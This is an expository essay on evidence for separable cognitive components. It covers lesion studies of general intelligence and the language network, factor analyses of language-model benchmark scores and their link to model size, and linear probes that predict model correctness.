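The brain's language areas respond somewhat when healthy adults judge the meaning of pictures, yet people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still make these judgements normally (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024, *The language network as a natural kind*). So testing the component claim requires evidence from brain damage as well as activation maps.

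If a patient loses one ability and keeps the others, that may not show that the abilities depend on different brain regions, because the lost ability may be the hardest one and any damage might affect it first. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs ability X but spares Y, while damage to another region impairs Y but spares X.

Still, lesions (areas of damaged tissue) make poor experiments, because nobody assigns them at random and researchers rarely have test scores from before the injury. Regions that share an artery also tend to be damaged together, because strokes follow the blood vessels. Suppose damage to region A lowers scores on a reasoning test by 10 points and damage to its neighbour B has no effect. Of 100 patients, 16 have damage to both, 4 to A alone and 4 to B alone. The 20 patients with damage to B have lost 8 points on average,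 and the other 80 have lost half a point. Damage to B therefore seems to lower scores by 7.5 points, and testing more patients with the same pattern of damage would not correct the error.

Lesions can also cut the fibres between two healthy regions, so a patient may lose an ability even though every region that carries it out is intact. And the brain may reorganise in the months between the injury and testing. Fedorenko and colleagues note that after early damage to the left hemisphere, a language network can develop on the right with no noticeable effect on language.

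### Lesion maps of *g*

To map *g*, researchers trace each patient's lesion on a scan and align the scans to a standard brain. Then, for each voxel, they compare the *g* scores of patients with and without damage there. Jan Gläscher, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues did this with 241 patients in 2010. They linked lower *g* to damage in frontal and parietal areas, mainly on the left, and in the fibres between them. In a Caltech news release, Adolphs pointed out that *g* could have depended on how the whole brain functions rather than on particular areas.

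Barbey, Colom and colleagues (2012), in *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*, found a network similar to Gläscher's in 182 American veterans with penetrating head injuries from the Vietnam War. Such injuries don't follow the arteries, so the agreement makes it less likely that Gläscher's map merely reflects the layout of the arteries. The researchers' maps of general intelligence and executive function also largely coincided, but the two scores correlated .87, so the maps would have looked alike even if many of their details were due to chance.

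The largest of these three studies, *Multivariate Lesion-Behavior Mapping of General Cognitive Ability and Its Psychometric Constituents* (Bowren et al., 2020), included 402 patients. *g* could be statistically separated from other abilities but not from working memory. The site most critical to *g* was in white matter deep beneath the left temporo-parietal junction, where several fibre tracts meet, including the arcuate fasciculus, which connects the front and back of the brain. The map also predicted *g* in a separate group of stroke patients, with a correlation of .42. It accounted for only about 18% of the variation between those patients, but chance patterns in the original sample could not have produced this correlation.

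Not every study points to the left hemisphere. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, found that fluid intelligence (another name for fluid reasoning) depended mainly on right frontal regions rather than a more widely distributed network. Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement, because batteries for *g* usually include many verbal tests, while tests of fluid intelligence often use shapes.

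A lower *g* score doesn't show that damage has hit a general ability, because the score is a weighted total. Barbey and colleagues computed it from 13 tests. Six of these measure verbal comprehension or working memory, and all six use words, letters or numbers. Suppose that a lesion lowers those six by one standard deviation each and leaves the other seven alone. The average of the 13 falls by 6/13, or .46. If every test loads .60 on *g*, which was the average in this study, any two tests correlate .36, and the standard deviation of the average is

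$$\sqrt{\frac{1+12\times .36}{13}}\approx .64$$

The patient's overall score therefore falls by .46/.64, or about .72 of a standard deviation, even though more than half of the tests are unaffected. This problem may also arise in practice, since the map of *g* overlapped most with the maps for verbal comprehension and working memory.

Proportionality, the criterion VanderWeele and Vansteelandt proposed, would be a stricter test. In the same study, a test of connecting numbers and letters in order loaded .708 on the general factor, and a planning puzzle loaded .436. A lesion that affects only *g* should therefore lower the first score about 1.6 times as much as the second. A lesion that lowers only one of the scores has affected something narrower than *g*.

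### Specific abilities with *g* removed

If damage to one area lowers many scores, maps of different abilities will all tend to include that area. In *Cognition disconnected*, Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this overlap. They studied 473 patients from the Iowa registry that Bowren and colleagues had used, so their results are not an independent replication. The patients had taken most of the 23 tests at least three months after injury.

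The researchers scored each ability using two models. The correlated-factors model has no general factor, so a patient's visuospatial score includes whatever visuospatial tests share with the rest of the battery. In the bifactor model, every test loads on *g* and on one or more narrower factors, and all the factors are uncorrelated, so the visuospatial score reflects only what is left after removing *g*.

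For example, two patients had low visuospatial scores in the first model, one with damage on the right side of the brain and the other with damage on the left. In the bifactor model, the patient with right-sided damage had average *g* and poor visuospatial ability, while the patient with left-sided damage had low *g* and intact visuospatial ability.

Across the whole group, removing *g* moved the map for processing speed from white matter on the left to mostly right-sided areas near the visual cortex. The map for verbal memory shrank to the inner part of the left temporal lobe and the adjacent area. Right-sided damage became significant for visuospatial ability. Sozer and colleagues also used scans of healthy people to estimate which connections each lesion would cut and which networks it would affect. With all three methods, the maps of different abilities became significantly less alike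 once *g* was removed.

Part of that last result would be expected even if lesion location had no effect on any of the abilities. As in the anatomical study by Kristanto and colleagues, all the maps come from the same people, so chance alone makes the maps for two abilities about as similar as the scores are correlated. The bifactor model makes the abilities uncorrelated, which in itself would make the maps less alike. The researchers checked that adjusting for age and lesion size did not also make the maps less alike, but those adjustments leave most of the correlation between scores in place.

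The places the maps moved to are better evidence. The memory map moved towards the inner temporal lobe, which decades of other research have linked to forming new memories, and removing *g* would not by itself cause that shift. The language map deserves less trust because, according to figures in the 2025 preprint by Sozer and colleagues, the language factor accounted for 52% of the differences in the total score on the language tests before they removed *g*, and only 25% afterwards.

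It is also unclear what the researchers removed when they adjusted for *g*. Patients who struggle to understand instructions may do badly on almost any test, and a bifactor model would attribute much of that poor performance to *g*. Sozer and colleagues reply that the battery had about as many visual tests as verbal ones, and that adjusting for language deficits did not have the same effect as adjusting for *g*. They do not settle why *g* maps to the left side of the brain. They note that even a small lesion can damage both the language network and the neighbouring multiple-demand network.

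### Do focal lesions cause only local deficits?

Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, use brain lesions to choose between theories of the positive manifold. Since very different models fit test scores about equally well, they treat each model as a set of causal claims and ask what should happen when damage lowers one ability. If abilities support one another, as in mutualism, the loss should spread to others. If *g* influences the abilities but they don't influence it, the loss should be limited to that ability.

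They conclude that focal lesions of the cortex (damage confined to one place) cause local deficits rather than deficits across all abilities. They therefore reject mutualism, network models, process sampling, and models in which broad abilities simply correlate. They retain hierarchical and bifactor models, and possibly one version of Thomson's sampling theory.

Interventions are the right kind of evidence, but some of these theories predict smaller effects of brain damage than the argument requires. In the earlier example of mutualism, each ability helped the other with a strength of .2. A lesion that lowered the first ability by 10 points would lower the second by only 2, which is hard to detect without scores from before the injury. Abilities may also help each other mainly during development. A child may need language to learn arithmetic, but an adult who loses language won't necessarily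 lose arithmetic.

Sampling theories can predict either outcome, depending on where the elements are. The three tests in the earlier example used 250, 490 and 640 of 1,000 elements and had loadings of .5, .7 and .8. Suppose damage destroys 20 elements at random, and each loss lowers the score by one point on every test that uses that element.

| Test | Expected loss in points | Standard deviation | Loss in standard deviations |
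|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 15.8 | .32 |
| B | 9.8 | 22.1 | .44 |
| C | 12.8 | 25.3 | .51 |

The losses are proportional to the loadings, as they would be if the damage had lowered a single *g*. But if similar tests use elements that lie close together, a focal lesion will mostly affect similar tests. Local deficits are therefore evidence against the version of sampling theory in which elements are scattered at random, but not against sampling theory in general. They are also compatible with process overlap theory, because damage to a purely spatial process should lower scores on spatial tests and leave the shared executive processes intact.

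Rejecting models with correlated abilities also seems premature. Two abilities can correlate because the same genes or schooling affected both, in which case damage to one would not affect the other.

If the lesion maps of *g* show damage to a general ability, then some focal lesions do have global effects. This could be consistent with Protzko and Colom's conclusion, which concerns the cortex, because Bowren and colleagues found the most critical site in white matter. *Rethinking the neuropsychology of g* also links *g* more to cut fibres than to the functional networks connected with a lesion. A small lesion where many tracts meet could impair several abilities at once, even if *g* isn't located in any one part of the brain.

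In a more direct exception, Arbula (2020) found that brain tumour patients with lesions in a confined part of the left frontal lobe had impairments across several abilities. However, tumours can press on or invade the tissue around them, so their effects may be more widespread than a scan suggests. Center for BrainHealth's *Focal brain lesions cause widespread disruption of the modular organization* describes a study of 35 patients with strokes, tumours or head injuries that suggests why location matters. Damage to regions that link different networks disrupted communication throughout the brain, while damage to regions that link areas within one network had more local effects. But the researchers measured how brain activity was organised, and a disrupted network does not necessarily lower scores on every test.

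Even if all focal deficits were local, that would not strongly support *g*. Hierarchical models pass Protzko and Colom's test because damage to a lower ability does not affect *g*. But if *g* were a separable part, damage to that part should impair every ability. Evidence that no focal lesion does this would count against the claim that *g* is a component, but it would not rule out *g* as a common cause, perhaps one spread throughout the brain.

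### Finding networks without factor analysis

Lesion maps of *g* start from a factor in test scores, whereas a localizer compares brain activity in two conditions chosen to differ in one respect. To find the language network, researchers scan someone reading sentences and then lists of pronounceable non-words. Both conditions require recognising letters, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The voxels that respond more to the sentences are that person's language areas.

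To locate the multiple-demand network, researchers compare a hard and an easy version of the same task, such as remembering eight locations in a grid and remembering four. The harder version requires more effort but has much the same format. Harder versions of many other tasks activate mostly the same regions.

The method doesn't require test scores or differences between people, so it works on a single person, and researchers have since adapted it to single language models. It also avoids a problem with average brain maps. The two networks lie side by side in the frontal lobe, and their exact positions vary between people, so the same point on a standard brain may belong to the language network in one person and the multiple-demand network in another. Fedorenko and colleagues report that averaging across people blurs the two networks together, and that one person's language areas stay much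 the same over several years.

The choice of contrast could still produce a grouping that doesn't exist in the brain. But researchers find much the same language areas with other contrasts, such as normal speech versus speech played backwards. They can also find the network without a language task, by grouping voxels whose activity rises and falls together while people rest.

### Damage to the two networks

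Frontal damage can impair both language and reasoning, and some philosophers and psychologists have regarded language as the basis of complex thought, so the two could easily depend on the same tissue. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues tested this in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, with 80 patients whose brain injuries were at least two years old. An earlier study of the same patients, *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* by Woolgar, Parr and colleagues, had found that frontal and parietal damage predicted a loss of fluid intelligence. But both lobes contain parts of both the multiple-demand network and the language network.

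The researchers had no localizer scans from before the injuries, so they used scans of healthy people (63 for the multiple-demand network and 220 for the language network) to estimate how much of each network a patient had lost. At each voxel, they calculated the proportion of healthy people who showed the localizer response, then added up these proportions across the patient's lesion. For example, two cubic centimetres of damage where 30% of healthy people showed the language response counts as 0.6 cubic centimetres of damage to the language network.

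To measure the loss of fluid intelligence, they compared each patient's scores on two problem-solving tests with the scores expected for the patient's age and IQ before the damage, which they estimated from a reading test. The table gives the correlations between damage and performance, where a negative number means that patients with more damage tended to do worse.

| Measure and patients | Multiple-demand damage | Language damage |
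|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence, all 80 | −.30 | .04 |
| Fluid intelligence, 44 with frontal lesions | −.26 | −.09 |
| Fluid intelligence, 46 with left-sided lesions | −.27 | .15 |
| Verbal fluency, adjusted for fluid intelligence, 79 patients | .17 | −.28 |

Verbal fluency here means naming as many words as possible that begin with a given letter. Woolgar and colleagues call the overall pattern a double dissociation, which is what the component claim predicts. The network maps came from healthy people, so the patients' scores were not used to define the networks.

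The fluency half of the dissociation is weaker than it looks, because before testing it, the researchers removed the part of fluency that fluid intelligence could predict. If damage to the multiple-demand network impairs fluency by impairing fluid intelligence, this adjustment would hide much of that effect. The result shows that damage to the language network affects a part of fluency that fluid intelligence doesn't predict, but it doesn't show that fluency doesn't depend on the multiple-demand network.

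The study also excluded patients with obvious aphasia, who would have provided the best evidence on whether reasoning survives severe language loss. With 80 patients, a correlation of .04 is compatible with a true value from about −.18 to .26, so language damage could still make a modest difference. Other research on aphasia provides some of the missing evidence. Fedorenko and colleagues cite patients who had lost much of their language but could still do mathematics, reason and work out what other people were thinking.

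A correlation of −.30 accounts for only 9% of the differences in how much fluid intelligence patients lost. Approximate maps must explain some of the rest, but damage to fibres or to regions outside both networks could also contribute, as Woolgar and colleagues acknowledge.

### The language network as a natural kind

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it exists in nature and isn't merely a convenient way for people to sort things. Gold is the usual example. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that the language network is also a natural kind, because its areas respond alike, work together and differ from the areas around them. The network's core is in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left.

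These areas respond to spoken, written and signed language, both when people understand it and when they produce it. In the experiments that Fedorenko and colleagues collected, the areas responded at least twice as strongly to language as to anything else, including music, arithmetic and faces. Other studies found little or no response to logic puzzles or computer code. Damage to these areas causes aphasia, although patients often recover quickly if the damage is small. Lasting aphasia usually follows more extensive damage, which suggests that some parts of the network can compensate for damage to others.

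The grouping has also changed in response to evidence beyond the localizer. Fedorenko and colleagues used to include an area in the angular gyrus, near the back of the brain, because it passes the localizer's test of responding more to sentences than to non-words. They later removed it because it also responds strongly to meaningful pictures, is only weakly connected with the other areas and does not respond to how complex a sentence's grammar is.

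The main objection, made by Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, is that the method is circular, because researchers define the network by its response to language and then test the same regions for language selectivity. But the localizer only picks voxels that respond more to sentences than to non-words. Those voxels could also respond strongly to music or arithmetic, so the later test could still find that the network isn't selective. The same general method, used to compare hard and easy tasks, finds regions that respond to almost any difficult task, so it doesn't guarantee selective regions. Fedorenko and colleagues also choose the voxels with one part of the data and measure their responses with another.

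Drijvers and colleagues' complaint about averaging is harder to dismiss. They argue that an isolated network appears only when researchers average over many kinds of language and many parts of the brain, and that specific kinds of language, such as particular grammatical forms, involve areas throughout the brain. On their view, the supposed language areas are hubs that coordinate a changing set of other regions. In posts replying to them, Fedorenko (2025) wrote that each region contains tens of voxels, not tens of thousands, and that single voxels also respond consistently to language. She accepted that many areas outside the network respond to meaning, but said that those within it respond only to language.

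Drijvers and colleagues also find it implausible that the network would still understand language if someone removed it from the brain, kept it alive and fed it text, and they are probably right. But the component claim requires only that losing the network impairs language and spares other abilities, which the evidence from aphasia supports fairly well. A hub that coordinates many other regions could still meet that requirement if it coordinates them only for language.

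Murphy and Woolnough (2024), in *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences*, object that Fedorenko's group relies too heavily on functional MRI and treats the network as more uniform than it is. Both sides agree that its posterior temporal part may be the hardest to replace. Researchers are also still revising the network's boundary. MIT's *The brain’s language network is more extensive than previously thought* describes later work in which Fedorenko's group found further language areas in places such as the cerebellum and hippocampus. Together, the areas make up about 5% of the brain's volume.

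### Networks and factors

The language network is a much better candidate for a component than any factor from a test battery, but it isn't a factor. A factor depends on differences between people, whereas nearly every adult has a language network and researchers can find it in a single person. People whose language network is in the right hemisphere instead of the left can use language equally well, so even a large difference in the network need not affect test scores.

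The language network doesn't neatly match a CHC ability in content either. The closest is comprehension knowledge, whose vocabulary tests use the language network, but people differ on those tests largely because of what they have read and learned. Sozer and colleagues didn't map this ability because it seems to withstand most brain damage and earlier work had failed to localise it well. The network also does less than the everyday word "language" implies. It responds just as strongly to unconnected sentences as to a coherent passage, so following a story depends on other networks too.

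Linguistics treats grammar and word meaning as separate topics, but Fedorenko and colleagues report that every part of the language network that combines words into sentences also processes the meanings of single words. A test battery might still yield separate grammar and vocabulary factors if, for example, some people read widely and others had more practice with complicated sentences. Those factors could predict scores well without corresponding to separate parts of the brain.

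Fluid reasoning and the multiple-demand network are a closer match, because damage to the network predicts loss of that ability. But people can score badly on a reasoning test without having lost tissue, and tissue loss doesn't explain why healthy people's scores differ. Hampshire and Owen also found that regions within this network form two sets that respond to different tasks. If damage to one set impaired memory but not reasoning, and damage to the other impaired reasoning but not memory, the network would be two components, even if a single factor described healthy people's scores well.

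## The general factor in language model benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring AI models. Researchers have borrowed factor analysis from psychology to find out what abilities explain the scores, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

Ryan Burnell and colleagues made the first such analysis in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They found three factors among 29 models, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, though the statistical fit was poor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac tested 591 models and found a positive manifold like the one in people, as they had expected. The average correlation was .73, and a general factor explained about 66% of the differences in scores. They also tried to group the benchmarks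 into broad abilities from the CHC model, but could not get an acceptable fit.

In human test batteries, *g* usually explains about 40% of the variance in scores. The larger share in language models isn't necessarily evidence that their intelligence is more general than people's, because models differ from one another in ways that people don't. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that the largest factors in both studies correlated with model size (the number of weights, or parameters, in the network). In the 2023 study of 29 models, the comprehension factor correlated .70 with the logarithm of size.

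### A general factor made only of size

An invented example shows what size can do. Suppose that a model's score on every benchmark is the logarithm of its size plus some noise, and that the noise on one benchmark is unrelated to the noise on any other:

$$\text{score}_i=\log_{10}(\text{size})+\text{noise}_i$$

Models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters have log sizes of 0, 1 and 2 if we count parameters in billions. With equal numbers of each, the variance of log size is 2/3. Suppose each benchmark score is log size plus independent noise with a variance of 1/3. Two benchmarks then share only size, so their covariance is 2/3. Each has a total variance of 1, so they correlate at .67.

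Many of the studies below report the share of the first principal component, which is the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. When *k* benchmarks all correlate *r* with one another, its share is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

For twelve benchmarks, this gives:

| Models in the sample | Variance of log size | Correlation between benchmarks | First component's share |
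|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters | .67 | .67 | 69% |
| 10 and 100 billion | .25 | .43 | 48% |
| 10 billion only | 0 | 0 | 8% |

The general factor is strong in the first row and gone by the last, where the figure is 8%, or one-twelfth. But no model has changed internally. A model with 10 billion parameters has the same weights and scores in all three rows, and only the models we compare it with differ.

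The common-cause claim is true in the first row, where size is the cause. But size, like temperature in the thermometer example, isn't a part that can be removed.

A general factor that tracks model size could still be real. Larger models may do better on every benchmark because they have more of some general capability. If so, adjusting for size would remove much of the variation in that capability. The adjustment can only show whether some models still do better across benchmarks than others of the same size.

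### How much of the real factor is size?

Kearns used 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. He analysed 19 subtasks of one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary five-factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the five factors explained together. This is a share of the common variance only, so it isn't comparable with the shares in the table. The logarithm of model size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on this factor, and Kearns concludes that the general factor in such studies is best explained as a proxy for size.

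His figures support the weaker claim that size explains part of the correlation between subtasks. When he removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation fell from .64 to .48. If size were the whole explanation, as in the invented example, it would have fallen to about zero. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also analysed more than 4,000 models from this leaderboard and linked about 40% of the variance in scores to size.

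What remains after adjusting for size may not be a general ability either. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified or merged versions of a few base models. A good base model could raise scores on every benchmark for all the models derived from it. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* therefore treats the shared base model as a confounder. Because so many entries are related, 4,395 of them also provide much less evidence than 4,395 independently trained models would.

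A more recent study, *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), resembles the invented example more closely. It gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks, such as repeating digits, to 54 models with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. The first component explained 39% of the variance and correlated .80 with log size. After the researchers removed the effect of size from every task, the first component explained 27%. Size clearly accounted for a large part of this general dimension, but not all of it.

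### Capabilities that depend on size

Kearns also proposed a model that includes size from the start, which he calls the structured capabilities model. Size influences several latent capabilities, and the capabilities influence the scores:

$$\text{capability}_k=w_k\log(\text{size})+\text{residual}_k$$

$$\text{score}'_i=\sum_k \text{loading}_{ik}\times\text{capability}_k+\text{error}_i$$

The weight *w*ₖ is how strongly capability *k* depends on size, and the residual allows models of equal size to differ. The prime on the score marks a transformation:

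$$\text{score}'=\log\frac{\text{score}-\text{guess rate}}{1-\text{score}}$$

Kearns also rescales the result for each subtask so that gains near the top of the scale, which are harder to make, count for more. On a subtask with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50%, an improvement from 90% to 95% counts twice as much as one from 75% to 80%.

With five capabilities, the model fits acceptably by the usual standards. It also does better than the same model without size on two measures that reward fit and penalise extra parameters. This confirms the undisputed point that size helps to predict the scores.

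In the new model, three factors replaced the dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns takes this as evidence that the dominant factor was illusory. But when he transformed the scores and left size out, he got almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation must have split the factor, and size contributed little. All three new factors also increase with size, so models that are high on one will tend to be high on the others. A general factor could therefore reappear one level up, like the higher-order *g* in the rotation example.

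Adding size to the statistical model raised the chi-square, which measures misfit, from 1,547 to 2,127. The expanded model assumes that size affects the 19 subtasks only through the five capabilities, which adds 14 degrees of freedom. If that assumption were correct, the chi-square should have risen by about 14, not 580. Size therefore seems to affect some subtasks in ways that the capabilities don't capture, although with thousands of language models even a small departure from the assumption would be detectable.

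Kearns then tested how well the capabilities predict scores on subtasks he had not used to estimate them. He withheld each subtask in turn, used the models with the lowest 80% of scores to learn how that subtask related to the capabilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for model size alone.

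The advantage over principal components was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask on working out when events happened. The advantage over size was much larger, so scores on other subtasks evidently contain useful information that a model's size does not. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the usual general factor is only size.

### Has the general factor weakened?

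*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) suggests that the general factor was strongest around early 2024 and has since declined. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance in these scores. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so he removed the trend over time from each benchmark, which lowered the figure to 77%.

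He then dropped the science benchmark and analysed each period separately:

| Release period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models were beginning to specialise, but acknowledges that four models are too few for a significance test. When he shuffled the scores in groups of seven models to remove any real relationship between benchmarks, the share was still 64% or more about one time in twenty. Chance has even more influence with four models, so the 64% is compatible both with unrelated benchmarks and with a general factor as strong as before.

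Even a real decline would not necessarily mean that models are specialising. In the invented example, leaving out the smallest models cut the share from 69% to 48% because the remaining models were more alike. The share can fall for a similar reason when the best models all approach the maximum score on a benchmark, as Krakauer notes they have on several.

Krakauer finds further signs of specialisation after removing the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between the five core benchmarks became negative, and the average of all ten was −.24, which he interprets as evidence of trade-offs between abilities. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on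 another. For five benchmarks with equal weights and equal remaining variances, the average correlation must be −1/4, whether or not there are trade-offs. The individual correlations are more informative, since competition mathematics still correlated positively with science (.59) and arithmetic with programming (.53).

The general factor still seems to be present in newer data. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard. These covered 89 distinct models, because some models were included at more than one reasoning setting. The first component explained 79% of the variance. Companies now rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. This reduced the main factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large enough that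 the true change could have been zero.

Benchmarks don't always produce a dominant factor, though. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance, and the researchers needed three factors. One benchmark correlated negatively with others in its group because it penalises models for refusing too readily, while the others reward refusals. By contrast, *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a creativity factor that explained 81.5% of the variance across 83 models, and 76.8% after an adjustment for fluid reasoning. The adjustment makes it less likely that the factor is just reasoning, but no less likely that it comes from model size or training data.

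### Prediction, comparison and parts

Zhu used eleven benchmarks to predict models' scores on each of four others that measure economically useful work, such as professional tasks. A simple average explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%, but the average did better with prediction methods based on decision trees. The economic benchmarks did not form a reliable separate factor. Someone choosing between models could reasonably start with the average and then look at the benchmarks closest to the intended use.

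This supports the summary claim, and it doesn't require a latent variable. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers can measure how broadly a model performs without assuming it has an underlying property called intelligence. Zhu's average is a measure of this kind.

The names given to narrower factors need separate evidence. Hou and colleagues sorted their 13 tasks into five groups from human psychology, including working memory and cognitive control, and tested whether the groups helped to predict scores in model families left out of the analysis. The groups did not reliably improve the predictions, and about 15% of all possible random groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. In 97 of 100 simulations with groups as distinct as those in one human sample, no more than 5% of random groupings did as well as the real ones. The test could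 therefore probably have detected groups that distinct in the language models. A task that measures working memory in people may measure something else in a language model, especially when the earlier letters or digits remain in its input.

A model's factor score is also relative, like a person's *g*, so it can change when researchers add other models to the analysis. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes an alternative that rates the difficulty of questions on each dimension. A model's ability on a dimension is roughly the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, so adding other models doesn't affect it.

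Good predictions are not enough to establish the common-cause claim. Hardy and colleagues found that further training after the main training run can move scores on some benchmarks in opposite directions. By VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's reasoning, this is evidence against the benchmarks sharing only a single factor. It is not evidence against a general factor alongside narrower ones, the structure Hardy and colleagues use in their main analysis.

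Researchers can rule out model size as the cause of a factor by studying variants of a single model, which are all the same size. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes 73 to 89 variants of each of three models, produced through training and prompting and scored on 19 behavioural traits. The same three factors appeared for all three models. These factors concern tendencies, not abilities, but they show which traits training and prompting tend to change together. This is more direct evidence about a model's internals than a leaderboard provides, but it doesn't identify a part of the model that produces the traits.

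The component claim needs other evidence because two different designs could produce the same general factor in the invented example. One design uses a single group of neurons for all twelve benchmarks, while the other uses a separate group for each. If larger models have larger groups, and scores improve with size in the same way under both designs, the correlations and the general factor will be identical. The designs give different results only when someone ablates one group of neurons, which lowers all twelve scores in the first design but just one in the second.

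## What a probe shows about a capability

Researchers often use probes to look for a capability in a model's activations. When a probe succeeds, people tend to say the model "has a representation of" the capability, which can mean very different things.

Suppose a model correctly continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". Its activations may contain information about the sentence, such as that the subject is plural, and information about the model itself, such as how likely it is to choose the right verb. A probe can detect either, but the component claim is about the machinery that finds the subject, ignores "cabinet" and raises the probability of "are".

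### How a linear probe works

A linear probe takes the activations *h*₁ to *h*_d at one layer and one token, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. A logistic function then turns the total into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1h_1+w_2h_2+\dots+w_dh_d+b)}}$$

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the property is present, and *b* is a constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of .50, a total of 2 gives .88, and a total of −2 gives .12.

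To train the probe, researchers collect activations for many labelled examples. They adjust the probe's weights to make *p* high when the property is present and low when it is absent, leaving the language model unchanged. They test the probe on new examples. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property gets a higher score than a random example without it. Guessing gives .5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

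A high AUROC shows that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the property, but not that anything in the model computes that sum.

### Predicting whether a model will be right

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict, before a model began to answer a question, whether its answer would be correct. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each question, they recorded the activations at the last token, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong.

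Their probe is especially simple. Its weights are the average activations for questions the model got right minus the average for questions it got wrong. They left out the logistic function. This doesn't affect the AUROC, because the function wouldn't change the order of the scores.

They trained the probe on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and tested it on other subjects too. For comparison, they trained a classifier that used only the text of the question, and they asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six models:

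| Test questions | Probe | Text-only classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New TriviaQA questions | .78 | .81 | .57 |
| Birth years of notable people | .75 | .66 | .58 |
| Which country a city is in | .84 | .68 | .63 |
| Simple arithmetic | .83 | .44 | .61 |
| Olympic gold medals | .66 | .61 | .55 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | .56 | .57 | .54 |

The text-only classifier did slightly better than the probe on trivia but transferred much worse to other subjects. The activations therefore contain something useful that the classifier could not get from the text. On simple arithmetic, however, the stated confidence of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of .91, compared with .84 for the probe.

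None of these methods did much better than guessing on the word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may have separate directions in the activations. But the trivia probe did well on simple arithmetic, so it may instead fail on questions that take several steps. A probe trained on the word problems reached 65–67% accuracy, compared with about 50% for the trivia probe, so the activations did contain some relevant information.

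Probes trained on the smaller sets of questions often had nearly unrelated weights and did not always transfer. The researchers think some of these probes relied on patterns specific to one subject. Trivia covers many subjects, which probably explains why the probe trained on it transferred best.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems, using logistic regression to predict success or failure. For a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the probe's AUROC was .84, compared with .64 for a classifier based on the words in the problem. But for GPT-OSS-20B, a model with adjustable reasoning effort, the probe's AUROC fell from .78 at low effort to .64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. This makes sense if a long chain of reasoning can change whether the model succeeds,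 because the probe uses only activations from before the reasoning starts.

The information may also be present in a form that a linear probe misses. At high effort, a small neural network used as a probe reached .76. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) likewise reports that probes with an attention mechanism consistently beat linear ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether their probes transfer between mathematics and programming.

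### The model's prospects or the question's difficulty

A probe could get these results even if models had no information about their own chances of answering correctly. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had some of the highest scores. The activations might only reflect how famous a person is. Models know more about famous people, so a probe could learn from its training labels that fame goes with correct answers. The activations would then contain information about the question, and only the probe would link that information to the model's success.

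Transfer between subjects doesn't rule this out, since cities can be famous too. One useful test would be to train a probe on one model's activations to predict whether a different model will be right. If that worked as well as predicting whether the first model will be right, the activations would probably contain information about questions in general and little about the first model itself.

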